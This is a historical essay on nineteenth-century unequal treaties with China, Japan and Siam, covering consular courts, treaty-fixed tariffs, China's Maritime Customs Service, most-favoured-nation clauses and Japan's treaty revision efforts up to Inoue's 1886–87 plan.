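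After the inquiry, the Japanese government accused the captain, John Drake, of manslaughter before the British court at Yokohama, which convicted him in December and sentenced him to three months in prison. A book review from The Japan Society calls the punishment unusually light, and by English standards it was, since the maximum was penal servitude for life. But Japanese law punished manslaughter by negligence with a fine of 20 to 200 yen. A Japanese court applying its own law could not have imprisoned Drake on that charge, which is probably one reason Japan's government did not object to the use of English law.

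Japanese critics had accused the consular courts of bias well before the *Normanton* sank. In 1876 Baba Tatsui, who had studied law in London, published a booklet there on the treaty with Britain. He argued that the courts could not be impartial because consuls had an interest in protecting their countrymen and most English residents were strongly prejudiced against the Japanese. In 1893 a Japanese political magazine called injustice "the general rule" in the British and American courts. Later historians repeated the charge, often citing Baba.

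Chang (1984), in *The Justice of the Western Consular Courts in Nineteenth-Century Japan*, tested the claim that these courts were generally partial to Westerners. According to Gray (1985), in *Review of The Justice of the Western Consular Courts*, Chang spent ten years looking for "mixed" cases, in which a Japanese person sued a foreigner or was the complainant in a criminal trial. He estimated that British and American consular courts heard about 2,800 such cases between 1859 and 1899, and other Western courts about 700. The charge of bias had rested largely on five famous cases from 1875 to 1895, all from British courts. Chang re-examined each one and concluded that no factual evidence supported the charge of general partiality. Hoare, in *Richard T. Chang. The Justice of the Western Consular Courts*, welcomed the book as a correction of bad history.

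Chang's finding is a strong argument against inferring general bias from the *Normanton*, because five cases out of roughly 3,500 reveal little about the rest. It is weaker evidence that Japanese people got justice from foreigners, since his total averages fewer than ninety cases a year for the whole country. Officials and merchants often settled disputes by mediation. Japanese traders who expected to lose, or could not afford an appeal in Shanghai, had good reason not to sue, and a study of trials leaves out those who did not.

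Baba also objected to judges who had a stake in one side, and fair verdicts do not answer that objection. A study of Japan does not establish how the consular courts behaved in China either.

### Was local law too cruel or too unpredictable?

The treaty powers justified their courts by pointing to tyranny and torture in Asian justice, and their fear had some basis. In 1784 Chinese officials executed a gunner from a British ship, the *Lady Hughes*, who had accidentally killed a Chinese resident while firing a salute. After that, the East India Company, which ran Britain's trade with China, stopped handing over British suspects. When the treaties came into force, courts in China and Japan could still lawfully torture suspects to get confessions.

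But the powers did not apply this reasoning consistently. Europeans in Latin America also complained of local injustice and lawlessness and asked for legal immunity. Kayaoglu points out that Western states never imposed extraterritoriality there, although they were easily strong enough to try. Hawaii, whose rulers had converted to Christianity, obtained full sovereign rights from Britain and France in 1846. A defender of the treaties could reply that Latin American law came from Europe and was therefore familiar to foreigners. That would explain the difference, but it would also mean that the powers objected to East Asian law because it was unfamiliar rather than because it was cruel.

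In *Legal Orientalism*, Ruskola makes a related criticism of the American treaty of 1844, asking how China's supposed lawlessness came to be assumed when it should have been checked. The *Lady Hughes* case gave foreigners some evidence for the assumption, but one execution sixty years earlier was a weak reason to exempt every American in China from Chinese courts.

The fear of torture was a reason to protect foreigners accused of crimes, but it hardly justified removing commercial disputes, such as an unpaid silk bill, from Japanese courts. The argument for removing those was that local law was unpredictable, and foreign merchants in Yokohama did complain bitterly about Japanese bankruptcy law. Yet the treaties made the law less predictable for Chinese and Japanese traders, because their rights against a customer depended on the customer's nationality.

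Several British politicians criticized extraterritoriality in the 1860s. Earl Grey, a former colonial secretary, told the House of Lords in 1863 that London would not be safe from plunder for a day if only French authorities could punish French criminals there and France had no court in the city. The next year he proposed confining extraterritoriality in Japan to the narrowest possible limits, but the Lords rejected the proposal. Henry Stanley, a former diplomat, observed in 1865 that British and French subjects managed without consular courts in South America.

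The British government replied that the courts were temporary. In 1872 the foreign secretary, Lord Granville, told Japanese envoys that Britain would yield jurisdiction "in precise proportion to their advancement in enlightenment and civilization". Cobbing notes that no stable measure of civilisation ever emerged. In 1902 Britain similarly promised China that it would give up its courts there once it was satisfied with the state of Chinese law. Both promises left Britain to decide when the other country had done enough, and in 1926 an international commission was still telling China to reform before extraterritoriality could end.

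## Customs duties fixed by treaty

The treaty powers fixed customs duties for commercial reasons, whereas they justified their courts by pointing to the faults of Asian law. Merchants at Canton before 1842 had paid charges that local officials changed at will, and Britain wanted low, published rates that China could not raise. A tariff is the list of duties a country charges on imports and exports, and tariff autonomy is its power to set those duties itself.

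A state without tariff autonomy loses revenue and a way to protect new industries from foreign competition. No single duty serves both purposes fully, because the imports it keeps out to protect local industry yield no revenue.

A state whose duties are fixed by treaty also loses a bargaining tool. Kawashima (2018), in *A European Political-Economic Space that Embraced Japan*, explains that European governments had a general rate for each article, set by their own legislatures, and a lower rate for countries with which they had a tariff treaty. A government charging 20 per cent on woollen cloth could offer to charge 10 if the other side cut its duty on raw silk. Japan was already bound to low rates and had no cuts to offer, so European governments charged its exports the high general rates. After new treaties in the 1890s let Japan raise some duties, Austria-Hungary cut its own on Japanese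 silk and copper. Britain, France and Germany made no such cuts, which suggests that Japan had lost some bargaining power, but probably not much.

### The rates

| Treaty terms | Import duties | Export duties |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1843 and 1858 | Fixed sums, mostly about 5 per cent of value | Mostly about 5 per cent |
| Siam, 1855 | 3 per cent | One tax on each product |
| Japan, 1858 | 5, 20 or 35 per cent | 5 per cent |
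| Japan, 1866 | Mostly about 5 per cent | About 5 per cent |

China's tariff of 1843, as printed in The Gazette, charged most goods a fixed amount of silver per unit of weight or length, and 5 per cent of value on anything it did not list. The 1858 rules in "The World and Japan" Database kept the 5 per cent rate and exempted much of what foreign residents ate, drank and used, including wine, spirits, cigars, butter, soap and cutlery.

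Japan got better terms at first. The 1858 schedule, as printed in the Directory and Chronicle for 1879, set duties of 5 per cent on ships' fittings, coal, steam machinery and a few other goods, 35 per cent on liquor and 20 per cent on almost everything else. But Britain's treaty moved cotton and woollen cloth, Britain's main exports, into the 5 per cent class.

Japan lost the higher rates after a show of force. In 1864 Britain, France, the United States and the Netherlands attacked the forts of the Choshu domain at Shimonoseki, which had fired on foreign ships. Their stated reason, in the *Shimonoseki Convention* of that October, was that the domain's hostility made it hard for the shogun to keep the treaties. In November 1865 the four powers' envoys arrived off Osaka with warships, and the shogunate promised in writing to revise the tariff to a general 5 per cent.

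The two sides signed the agreement on 25 June 1866. The *Tariff Convention between Japan, France, Great Britain, Netherlands and the United States*, as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, put the new rates into effect at Yokohama six days later, before any home government had ratified them. The duty on liquor fell from 35 per cent to 5 per cent. The tariff as a whole could not be revised until July 1872, though any party could ask for the timber duty to become a fixed sum after six months and for the tea and silk duties to be recalculated after two years. The convention also confirmed that Japanese merchants could trade abroad and buy foreign ships, which the shogunate had long forbidden.

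### When prices moved

Most of these duties were fixed sums of money, so the real rate changed with prices. If a tariff charges 5 on goods worth 100 and their price rises to 160, the merchant still pays 5, which is now about 3.1 per cent. The duty would have to rise to 8 to restore the original 5 per cent. If the price falls to 80, the same duty of 5 becomes 6.25 per cent.

Prices fell after 1843, so China's fixed duties took a larger share of the goods' value than Britain had intended, and the 1858 agreement lowered them. Prices later rose, but the powers left the 1858 list in place for more than forty years. They did not agree to restore what *The British Commercial Treaty with China* of 1902 calls an "effective 5 per cent" until the 1901 settlement after the Boxer rising, an anti-foreign revolt that foreign armies had put down. That settlement also made China pay the powers a huge indemnity,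 partly out of customs revenue. They were probably more willing to accept a higher Chinese tariff because much of the money was coming to them.

### The Maritime Customs Service

In China, foreigners ran the customs houses as well. Horowitz, in *The Chinese Maritime Customs Service, 1854–1949*, traces this to Shanghai, where rebels had driven out the Chinese collectors. The foreign consuls feared that the treaty system would collapse if nobody paid duty, so in 1854 they had foreign inspectors take over. After the Second Opium War, the Qing government's new foreign office, the Zongli Yamen, adopted the arrangement and extended it to every treaty port.

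Its first head, Horatio Nelson Lay, lasted only until 1863. He had bought a flotilla of gunboats for the Qing and then revealed that its British commander would take orders only from him. The Qing sent the ships back and dismissed him. His successor, Robert Hart, told his staff that they worked for "a Chinese, and not a foreign Service" and held the post until he died in 1911.

Under Hart, the customs house calculated what a merchant owed, but the merchant paid the money into a Chinese bank. The customs house reported its assessment to Beijing separately. Local officials therefore had less chance to hide what came in, and the central government controlled this revenue better than any other tax. The money funded much of the government's programme of arsenals, shipyards and other modern projects.

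Hart's service did much more than assess duty. Donna Brunero's *Britain's Imperial Cornerstone in China* lists lighthouses, harbours, quarantine, the post and patrols against pirates among its responsibilities. In ante's *Legal Order from Disorder* (2026), an essay on a history blog, Li Cao adds that the service was involved in more than sixty treaties and agreements. He sees it as a third party that profited from its position between China and the West and worked above all for its own survival.

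The Qing kept some control over the customs service. In 1906 they moved it to a new bureau despite protests from foreign diplomats. But after forty years Hart had made no serious effort to bring Chinese staff into its management, and Britain had obtained a promise that the next head would be British.

Debt changed the customs service more than anything Hart did. In 1874 China borrowed £627,675 abroad at 8 per cent, with customs revenue as security. *The Economic Consequences of the Opium War* (Keller and Shiue, 2021) notes that such pledges let China borrow more cheaply. The early loans were small, but after Japan defeated China in 1895 and demanded 200 million taels of silver, China's foreign debt grew to about £56 million by 1900. The Boxer indemnity added 450 million taels, roughly twelve years of customs receipts at the 1915 level.

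When revolution broke out in October 1911, several provinces with treaty ports declared independence, and the lenders worried about the security for their loans. Hart's successor, Francis Aglen, agreed with the foreign representatives that the customs service would collect the duties itself, hold the money and pay the foreign debts. He later wrote that the service rested "in the last resort not on the Government but on the foreign powers". Until it regained the right to set its rates in treaties of 1928–30, China could not raise its duties freely or spend the proceeds before its creditors had taken their share.

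### Taxes on the road inland

Fixed import duties would have mattered less if China could have taxed foreign goods after they left the port. In the 1850s provincial governments began charging likin, a tax on goods passing barriers on roads and rivers. The Treaty of Tianjin, printed in The Gazette, let a British merchant avoid all such charges with a single payment of 2.5 per cent. Foreign cloth could then travel from Shanghai to the far west of China for a total of 7.5 per cent, including import duty, while Chinese cloth on the same river was taxed at one barrier after another. Local officials often ignored the exemption, as British merchants complained. Where officials respected it, Chinese cloth could be taxed more heavily than foreign cloth.

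In the 1902 treaty, Britain offered to accept a surtax on foreign goods at the port if China abolished likin. The surtax would be one and a half times the 5 per cent duty, bringing the total to 12.5 per cent. The exchange required the other treaty powers' agreement and never took effect. Japan could not collect even the 2.5 per cent transit duty that China charged. The *Treaty of Amity and Commerce* ("The World and Japan" Database), Harris's treaty of 1858, exempted imports from every inland tax once they had paid the customs duty.

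### What governments taxed instead

In Japan the tax burden fell mainly on farmers. *Mr. Bingham to Mr. Evarts*, an October 1879 dispatch from John Bingham, the American minister in Tokyo, enclosed a report on the treaties by the city's chamber of commerce. In that year's budget the land tax supplied 74 per cent of the government's revenue, while customs supplied 3.9 per cent, or 2.18 million yen out of 55.65 million. (The chamber printed 2.7 per cent, apparently from another year's accounts.) By the chamber's figures, customs supplied 57 per cent of revenue in Canada, about 50 per cent in the United States, 25 per cent in Britain and 10 per cent in France. Even Britain, the leading advocate of free trade, taxed imports such as tea and tobacco for revenue, which the treaties hardly let Japan do.

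The chamber calculated that an average quarter-acre of rice land produced a crop worth about 5.58 yen. Seed, manure and other costs took 1.86 yen, and the land tax and local tax took another 1.42, leaving the owner 2.30. Taxes therefore took nearly two-fifths of what remained after costs.

Higher import duties would have helped these farmers only a little. If Japan had tripled its customs revenue without losing any trade, the extra 4.4 million yen would have paid for a land tax cut of about a tenth. The chamber also wanted to abolish export duties, because silk, tea and rice made up two-thirds of exports and the duty came out of the growers' income. Abolishing them would have used up part of the extra revenue.

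The government had already turned to taxes on liquor, tobacco and legal documents, and the chamber thought it could not raise them much further. Siam relied on its tax farms, above all those for opium, spirits and gambling. These raised money without changing the 3 per cent import duty, but they made the government dependent on its subjects' addictions. China relied on land tax, likin and a salt monopoly. By 1914 it had pledged the salt revenue to foreign lenders too.

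A government that cannot protect a business with a duty can still subsidise it, as Japan did with the Mitsubishi shipping company. In 1879 Mitsubishi owned 37 of the country's 180 steamers. Its ships made 279 runs between Tokyo and Kobe in 1878, while foreign merchants in Kobe counted only eighteen foreign vessels carrying Japanese goods in or out of the port over seventeen months. A subsidy does not raise prices for customers, but it costs the treasury money, whereas a duty brings money in. Japan's treasury was short of money partly because of the treaties.

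### Low duties and new industries

The case for protecting a new industry depends on its costs falling with practice. Suppose foreign yarn reaches Yokohama at 100 a bale and a new Japanese mill cannot spin it for less than 115. With a 5 per cent duty the import sells for 105 and the mill closes, but with a 20 per cent duty the import sells for 120 and the mill survives. If the mill's costs drop to 95 after ten years, the government can remove the duty.

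A tariff that protects new mills makes yarn more expensive for weavers and their customers, so it is worthwhile only if the later gains are larger, and some sheltered industries never learn to produce cheaply. Mill owners who are sure of future profits could borrow to cover early losses instead. The argument for protection is therefore strongest where credit is scarce, or where rivals can copy at no cost what the first mill spent money to learn. Both conditions plausibly existed in Japan in the 1870s.

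The Tokyo chamber applied this reasoning to shipping. It wanted the trade between Japanese ports closed to foreign vessels, because their more experienced crews would discourage Japanese shipbuilding and the training of sailors. It was less consistent about imported goods. To reassure critics that higher duties would not ruin trade, it pointed out that people had bought more foreign goods when import prices rose in recent years. If buyers behaved that way, a higher duty would have raised revenue without protecting any Japanese producer.

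Others think open trade spurred industry. Nakabayashi, in *Imposed Efficiency of Treaty Port*, argues that the markets forced on Japan set off its industrialisation. Japanese producers had sold in scattered local markets, and the treaty port gave them a single price to plan around. His main case is silk reeling, the unwinding of cocoons into thread. This case illustrates well what open ports could do, but it is of little use for judging import duties, because Japan exported silk and did not need to keep foreign silk out.

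Low duties also made foreign machinery cheaper for Japanese mills. This is a weak defence of the treaties, because a government free to set its own tariffs could have admitted machines duty-free and taxed cloth. Japan's 1858 tariff partly followed this pattern, charging 5 per cent on steam machinery and 20 per cent on most finished goods, though not on textiles. The 1866 convention removed most of the difference between these rates.

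Kawashima summarises research finding that countries which raised tariffs between the 1890s and the 1910s did not perform worse economically. This does not establish that higher duties caused growth, because a fast-growing country may raise its duties for other reasons.

Japanese industry grew even under the treaties. By 1897 Japan exported more cotton yarn than it imported, two years before its new tariff came into force and fourteen years before it won full tariff autonomy in 1911. Its currency may have given it some accidental protection, because it was tied to silver, which was losing value against gold, and so British goods became steadily more expensive. China also used silver and had much the same 5 per cent duty, yet its factories grew far more slowly. The tariff therefore cannot explain why Japan's industry grew faster than China's, although both countries might have industrialised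 sooner with higher duties on cloth and yarn.

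## The most-favoured-nation clause and the spread of concessions

Britain's most-favoured-nation clause entitled it to the lowest tariff rate that Japan gave anyone, and the other treaty powers held similar clauses. These clauses spread each new concession to all the powers, and later made it hard for the host states to take any back. If Britain had agreed in the 1870s to let Japan charge 20 per cent on cotton cloth, British merchants could still have paid 5 per cent for as long as French merchants did.

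### How the clauses differed

A most-favoured-nation clause is mutual if both states promise such treatment and one-sided if only one does. It is unconditional if the holder gets each new privilege without giving anything in return, and conditional if the holder must match the concession the first recipient made. Suppose Japan halves its duty on French wine because France has halved its duty on Japanese silk. Under an unconditional clause, Germany gets the lower rate for its own wine at once. Under a conditional clause, Germany must first offer Japan a cut of similar value.

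The United States usually took the conditional view. In the 1880s, importers of sugar from the Danish West Indies wanted the duty-free entry that Hawaiian sugar enjoyed. The Supreme Court refused because Hawaii had given trade concessions in return and Denmark had not. A State Department paper published by GovInfo cites this ruling and another on the American treaty with the Dominican Republic, whose most-favoured-nation clause did not mention concessions in return.

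One-sided most-favoured-nation clauses predate the treaty ports. Murase (1976), in *The Most-Favored-Nation Treatment in Japan's Treaty Practice during the Period 1854–1905*, traces them to seventeenth-century agreements with the Ottoman and Mughal empires. Murase described the clause Perry obtained from Japan in 1854 as "unilateral in obligation, unlimited in scope, and unconditional in operation", as quoted by Sergio Inclán, a Mexican trade official, in the Japanese magazine JOI (2018).

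Japan might have had a mutual clause four years later, when Harris offered most-favoured-nation treatment for Japanese people and ships in the United States. According to Japanese diplomatic records, the shogunate's negotiators declined. Murase mentions another account, in which Harris withdrew the offer when Japan insisted on export duties, and the Japanese side did not protest. The shogunate still forbade its subjects to travel abroad, so the promise would have been of little immediate use.

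### One privilege from 1844 to 1858

Britain obtained the first such clause from China in a treaty signed on 8 October 1843 at the Bogue, the river passage below Canton. Article VIII, as printed in "The World and Japan" Database's *Supplementary Treaty Signed at the Bogue (Treaty of the Bogue)*, records that the emperor had already opened the new ports to every nation that traded at Canton. British subjects would also receive any "additional privileges or immunities" he later gave those nations' subjects or citizens. Britain made no matching promise, though it agreed not to use the article as an excuse for unnecessary demands.

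The United States obtained a wider clause nine months later. The *Treaty of Wang-Hea (Treaty of Wanghia)*, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, gave the American government and its citizens a share in advantages "of whatever description" that China gave to any other nation. Under Article XXXIV, the two governments would also discuss minor changes to the parts of the treaty on commerce and navigation after twelve years, a provision that Britain did not have. France's treaty, signed at Whampoa near Canton in October 1844, included most-favoured-nation treatment and a right to renegotiate after twelve years.

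Britain then claimed that its own most-favoured-nation clause gave it the right to renegotiate. Sir John Bowring put the demand to Ye Mingchen, the governor-general at Canton. Ye replied on 30 June 1856, three days before the American treaty's twelve years were up. According to the catalogue of The National Archives in London, he called the demand groundless because the American treaty provided for revision and the British one did not. He also disputed Bowring's reading of the clause.

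Ye had a good case. The Bogue clause covered privileges given to foreign "subjects or Citizens", whereas the right to reopen a treaty belongs to a government. Even on Bowring's reading, Britain could claim only what the Americans had, the right to discuss minor commercial changes. But the British demands listed in the encyclopedia article *Second Opium War* included access to all of China for British merchants, legal opium and an ambassador in Beijing.

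Britain got most of what it wanted through war. Article LIV of the *Treaty Between Great Britain and China*, signed at Tianjin in 1858, also closed a gap in the earlier wording by covering privileges granted to "the Government or subjects of any other nation". Lord Elgin used almost the same sentence in the treaty he signed with Japan two months later.

The American treaty of 1858, also in "The World and Japan" Database, shows how a power could benefit from concessions won by others. Article VI provided that if China let another friendly nation's representative live in Beijing, an American representative could live there too, without further permission. Within days, Britain obtained the right to have a representative live there.

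### States that had used no force

Sweden-Norway's treaty of March 1847 gave it the same claim on future concessions. The text in Liljewalch's *Chinas handel, industri och statsförfattning* (1848) follows the American clause almost word for word. It even grants privileges to the "citizens" of Sweden and Norway, although the next article calls the same people subjects of the king. The two kingdoms had so small a presence that the American legation in Beijing later acted as their intermediary with the Chinese government, according to a dispatch published by the U.S. State Department. Belgium's treaty of 1865 also covered present and future favours, according to the government's summary for its parliament, La Chambre.

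Japan had fifteen treaty powers by the end of 1869. The University of Pittsburgh's *Treaty Ports* lists five original ones, six more by the fall of the shogunate and four afterwards. One of the last four was Austria-Hungary, whose 1869 treaty had 24 articles, compared with 14 in Harris's. According to Murase, the provisions it clarified or enlarged allowed foreign ships to carry Japanese goods between the open ports, let merchants reclaim export duty on goods they landed at another open port within six months, and required Japan to consult the treaty powers on nearly all its trade regulations.

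Every other country with a most-favoured-nation clause in its treaty with Japan could claim the terms Japan had granted Austria-Hungary. British steamers could therefore take part in the coastal shipping that the Tokyo chamber of commerce wanted to close to foreigners in 1879.

### Why Qing officials accepted the clause

The Qing fully supported both the most-favoured-nation clause and extraterritoriality in the early treaties, according to *The Second Opium War and the Treaty of Tianjin*, a US government history reposted by Brewminate. If Britain alone had had access to the new ports, American and French merchants would have had to trade through British firms or under the British flag, making Britain even stronger. Equal treatment prevented any single power from gaining a special position. It also let the emperor present access to the ports as his gift to all foreigners.

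This reasoning was partly sound. Murase observes that a state in sole control of a colonized region usually reserved the best terms for its own trade, while states competing for the same region used one-sided clauses to secure "equality in exploitation". China did avoid domination by one power for most of the century, but the rivalry that produced the clauses may have protected it more than the clauses did.

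The officials probably underestimated how much the clauses would limit China's bargaining. Once several powers held unconditional clauses, China could not win one power's help by offering it a privilege that its rivals would lack. China also could not easily attach conditions to a privilege, as Prince Gong, the head of the Zongli Yamen, discovered in 1862.

The dispute was about Knight, an American merchant who was also consul at Newchwang (Niuzhuang), a northern port. The American treaty did not mention the port, so Americans traded there by using their most-favoured-nation clause to claim the access granted by the British treaty. In letters enclosed with *Mr. Burlingame to Mr. Seward*, a dispatch from Anson Burlingame, the American minister in Beijing, the prince argued that Americans who claimed this privilege must also accept the rules that went with it. He believed the British and French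 treaties barred merchants from serving as consuls.

Burlingame replied that those treaties contained no such ban, and that the United States would not have to accept the conditions anyway. He nevertheless asked Washington to send salaried consuls. Although the dispute concerned a rule attached to a privilege rather than something given in exchange for it, his answer is hard to reconcile with the view American courts later took of sugar duties.

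### Why each power waited for the others

The most-favoured-nation clause created a problem for any power willing to accept higher duties. That power's merchants could still claim the lowest rate any other nation paid, so the host state would gain nothing unless the power gave up that claim, which would leave its merchants paying more than their rivals.

In a simple game with invented figures, Britain and France each earn 10 a year from trade under a 5 per cent duty. The host state offers to open its interior to any power that accepts higher duties and gives up its claim to the old rate. Access to the interior is worth 4 to each power.

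- If both accept, each one's existing trade falls to 8, and the interior brings its total to 12.
- If Britain alone accepts, it loses customers to France. Its existing trade falls to 5 and its total is 9.
- France's trade then rises to 11, and its unconditional clause lets it into the interior as well, for a total of 15.

The table gives one power's earnings.

| | The other refuses | The other accepts |
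|---|---|---|
| It refuses | 10 | 15 |
| It accepts | 9 | 12 |

Each power does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and earn 10, although each would earn 12 if both accepted. Under a conditional clause, France can no longer enter the interior without accepting the duties, so refusing while Britain accepts brings it 11 instead of 15. Each power then does better to accept if the other does, but neither wants to go first, because accepting alone still brings only 9.

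A host state with treaties with fifteen powers had to persuade all of them to accept a revision, even those with hardly any trade, because under the clause the others could claim any low tariff rate that survived in one treaty. Inclán calls the one-sided clause the main obstacle to revising Japan's treaties.

A power that held a privilege only through the clause was in a weaker position than one whose own treaty granted it. Murase cites a 1952 case in which the United States claimed tax immunities in Morocco, arguing that its clause had in effect written other states' privileges into its own treaty. The International Court of Justice rejected this, holding that such clauses were meant to keep foreign states equal. By that logic, a privilege held only through the clause ends when the last state with a direct right to it gives it up. This would have helped Japan only a little, because its treaty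 powers mostly had courts and fixed duties written into their own treaties.

### The American convention of 1878

Terashima Munenori, Japan's foreign minister from 1873 to 1879, persuaded the United States to become the first treaty power to agree that Japan could set its own customs duties. The two countries signed a convention in 1878 and ratified it the next year. The United States kept its consular courts in Japan, however. According to the text printed in Directory and Chronicle's *Treaty Between Japan and the United States*, these courts would still hear cases against Americans who broke Japan's customs rules and would hand over any fines to Japan.

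Under Article 10, the convention would take effect only when the other treaty powers had concluded similar ones. They did not, so it never took effect. China's 1928 tariff treaty with the United States faced the same obstacle.

In the game, Article 10 protected the United States from a payoff of 9, because the United States gave up nothing unless the other powers did too. If every power had faced the same payoffs, each could safely have signed on the same condition and raised its payoff from 10 to 12. Their refusal suggests that the payoffs differed. Britain sold Japan a lot of cloth, so it could reasonably prefer the old tariff even to higher duties on every power's goods. The convention's failure is therefore good evidence that one large power could block the rest, but weak evidence that Britain refused because it feared its rivals.

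Japan next tried to change the clause itself. In 1882 the foreign minister, Inoue Kaoru, proposed a mutual clause limited to commerce and navigation. Each state would receive any favour the other granted to a third country, but would have to give compensation of equal value if the favour had been granted as part of a bargain. According to JOI, the powers agreed at a conference in 1886 to narrow the clause's scope, but opposition from some of them kept it one-sided and unconditional.

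### Mexico and the Japanese interior

Japan got the clause it wanted from Mexico, which had no earlier treaty with it to protect. Mutsu Munemitsu, Japan's minister in Washington, signed the treaty there on 30 November 1888. Three articles of the text in "The World and Japan" Database worked together:

- Article IV let Mexicans live and trade anywhere in Japan, "in consideration of the several stipulations contained in this Treaty".
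- Article V made most-favoured-nation treatment mutual and conditional.
- Article VIII put Mexicans in Japan under Japanese law and courts, and Japanese in Mexico under Mexican ones.

Few Mexicans were likely to use the access to Japan's interior that Article IV granted, but British merchants had long wanted it. Okuma Shigenobu, who had become foreign minister in February 1888, maintained that other nations could have the same access only if they, like Mexico, submitted to Japanese courts.

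Britain answered on 29 July 1889, eleven days after Japan published its treaty with Mexico, and France followed in August. The British minister in Tokyo had instructions to claim everything that Mexicans had received, including travel and residence, under Article 23 of Britain's 1858 treaty with Japan. Whenever he asked for passports for British travellers, he was to add that the request did not weaken this claim. He was also to make clear that Britain still wanted a new treaty satisfactory to both sides.

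Article 23 supports arguments on both sides. It promised Britain "free and equal participation" in all privileges without mentioning payment, which favours the British reading. But a British merchant living inland under his own consul's jurisdiction would have had more privileges than any Mexican, which is hard to call equal participation.

Okuma chose his legal theory to suit his purpose. Murase found that he applied it only to the opening of the interior and kept it out of tariff bargaining because he expected it to cause complications there. He was also willing to include unconditional clauses in new treaties between equals. He negotiated with seven major powers and expected the smaller ones to follow.

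Murase concludes that the Mexican treaty "did stimulate the process of treaty revision". Inclán goes further and calls it the precedent that led to revised treaties with the United States and Germany a year later. Those treaties are weaker evidence than he suggests, because Japan never put them into force. Okuma's successor, Aoki Shuzo, objected that they temporarily kept consular jurisdiction and placed foreign judges on Japanese courts. The treaty with Mexico gave Japan a working example and a bargaining position, but the powers remained united on treaty revision until Britain signed a new treaty in 1894.

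Most-favoured-nation treatment continued to cost Japan revenue. In the new treaties of the 1890s, Japan conceded fixed tariff rates on 59 items to the largest trading powers. The other treaty powers received the same rates through their own most-favoured-nation clauses.

### Japan's own clause in China

Japan meanwhile wanted the same advantage over China. The Sino-Japanese treaty of 1871 had no most-favoured-nation clause, and Inoue Kowashi, a Japanese official in later talks with China, wrote that the omission was intentional. He complained that Japanese merchants could not join in China's inland trade, and that duties and internal taxes on their goods were normally much higher than on Western goods. He predicted that with such a clause Japan would "reap tremendous benefit forever in the future".

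Japan obtained a one-sided most-favoured-nation clause in its new commercial treaty with China in 1896. Murase finds that only Japan received consular courts and fixed duties under its 1898 treaty with Siam, although the treaty looked mutual. When China later sought something in return for its own people, Japan promised to do its utmost to secure them the best treatment Japanese law allowed. Murase thinks this promise was included to spare the Chinese negotiator embarrassment, since it did not oblige Japan to treat Chinese residents as well as other foreign residents.

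## Japan's revision of its treaties, 1871–1911

From July 1872, Japan could ask for changes to its 1858 treaties. After five failed attempts to revise them, it closed the consular courts in 1899 and recovered control of its customs duties in 1911. Foreign merchants wanted to live and trade in the interior, beyond the treaty ports, but Japan would not allow this unless they were subject to Japanese courts. Much of the bargaining was over who would sit as judge, what law would apply, and how soon the change would take effect.

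### The Iwakura Mission

Iwakura Tomomi, one of the new imperial government's highest ministers, left Yokohama for the United States and Europe on 23 December 1871. His deputies included Kido Takayoshi, Okubo Toshimichi and Ito Hirobumi. Nish (1998) estimates in *The Iwakura Mission in America and Europe* that half the government's senior leaders went on the journey, which lasted until September 1873.

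The Iwakura Mission set out to study foreign institutions, not to negotiate new treaties. In a letter to President Grant, which appears in Children and Youth in History's *Emperor Meiji to President Grant on Iwakura Mission, 1871*, the emperor explained that Japan's institutions were so different from those of other countries that it could not expect to be their equal at once. The government would consider revising the treaties after the mission returned.

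The envoys met Hamilton Fish, the American secretary of state, on 11 March 1872 and asked him to postpone the date for revision and to discuss what a later treaty might contain. They also told him that they had authority to sign one. Fish replied that they could discuss a treaty but had no power to sign it.

JACAR's *Treaty revision negotiations by the Iwakura Mission and their legacy*, from a Japanese government archive, describes how the plan then changed. Ito and Mori Arinori, Japan's representative in Washington, urged the others to negotiate a full treaty immediately. Okubo and Ito sailed back to Japan to get the authority they lacked and returned to Washington on 22 July. By then Iwakura and Kido had decided to sign only at a joint conference of the treaty powers in Europe. Fish refused this at the eleventh meeting, held that same day, and the talks ended.

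A joint conference made sense for Japan because of the most-favoured-nation clauses. But it offered Fish nothing he could not get alone, and Japan had not yet made the reforms its own emperor had called necessary.

In London the envoys asked whether extraterritoriality could end soon. Nish reports that Lord Granville said it could end as soon as Japan had a proper code of laws and courts that Britain could trust. Japan could at least start writing the code.

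### Terashima puts the tariff first

As early as 1873, Italy was ready to trade jurisdiction for access to Japan's interior. Italian merchants wanted to reach the inland silk districts and seemed willing to give up some of their legal protection to do so. Italy backed away after the other powers put pressure on it. James Hoare describes the episode in *The Revision of Japan's Early Commercial Treaties*, a set of symposium papers (Cortazzi, Hoare and colleagues, 1999).

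Terashima Munenori, who became foreign minister in 1873, postponed the issue of foreign consular courts and asked only for control of customs duties, because the government needed the money. It had cut the land tax in January 1877 after peasant revolts, and it spent most of that year fighting a rebellion in the southwest. In return, Terashima offered to abolish export duties and open two more ports. The United States accepted in the convention of 1878, but Britain did not, and the convention had no effect without the other powers' agreement.

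Terashima had also chosen to negotiate over duties, which the Japanese public cared about less than foreigners' exemption from Japanese courts. In the winter of 1877–78, customs officers at Yokohama caught John Hartley, a British merchant, importing opium, which the treaties banned. The British consular court acquitted him on one charge because it accepted that the opium was for medical use. Newspapers soon asked why the government was bargaining over duties when it could not punish a smuggler. Terashima left office in September 1879.

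### Inoue and the foreign judges

His successor, Inoue Kaoru, wanted both higher duties and an end to the consular courts. The Dutch minister leaked Inoue's first proposals to a Yokohama newspaper in July 1880. In 1882 Inoue gathered the powers' envoys in Tokyo for a preliminary conference and offered to open the whole country to foreigners who accepted Japanese jurisdiction.

Sir Harry Parkes, then the British minister in Tokyo, opposed the 1882 terms, but Ernest Satow, a British diplomat who had worked under him, in effect recommended accepting them in an 1883 memorandum. In 1895, after returning to Japan as minister, Satow agreed with a missionary friend that accepting the terms would have spared everyone much of what followed.

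Inoue also tried to make Japan look familiar to foreign negotiators. In 1883 he opened the Rokumeikan, a Western-style building in Tokyo where officials and their wives entertained foreigners at balls and dinners. JACAR presents this as part of a policy of Westernisation meant to help the treaty talks, but it also made Inoue easier for his critics to attack.

The full conference opened in May 1886. By the following April it had agreed on a plan:

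- Japan would open the interior to foreigners within two years.
- Japanese courts would hear cases involving foreigners, but most of the judges in those cases would be foreign.
- Japan would bring in legal codes on Western principles and send the texts to the powers.
- Import duties would roughly double.

The most damaging criticism came from inside the government. Gustave Boissonade, a French jurist who had drafted Japan's penal code, argued that the plan was worse than the treaties it would replace. Under the existing treaties, Japanese defendants went before Japanese judges, but under Inoue's plan a farmer sued by a foreigner could face a mainly foreign bench anywhere in the country. Tani Kanjo, the minister of agriculture and commerce, returned from Europe that summer, attacked the plan and resigned.

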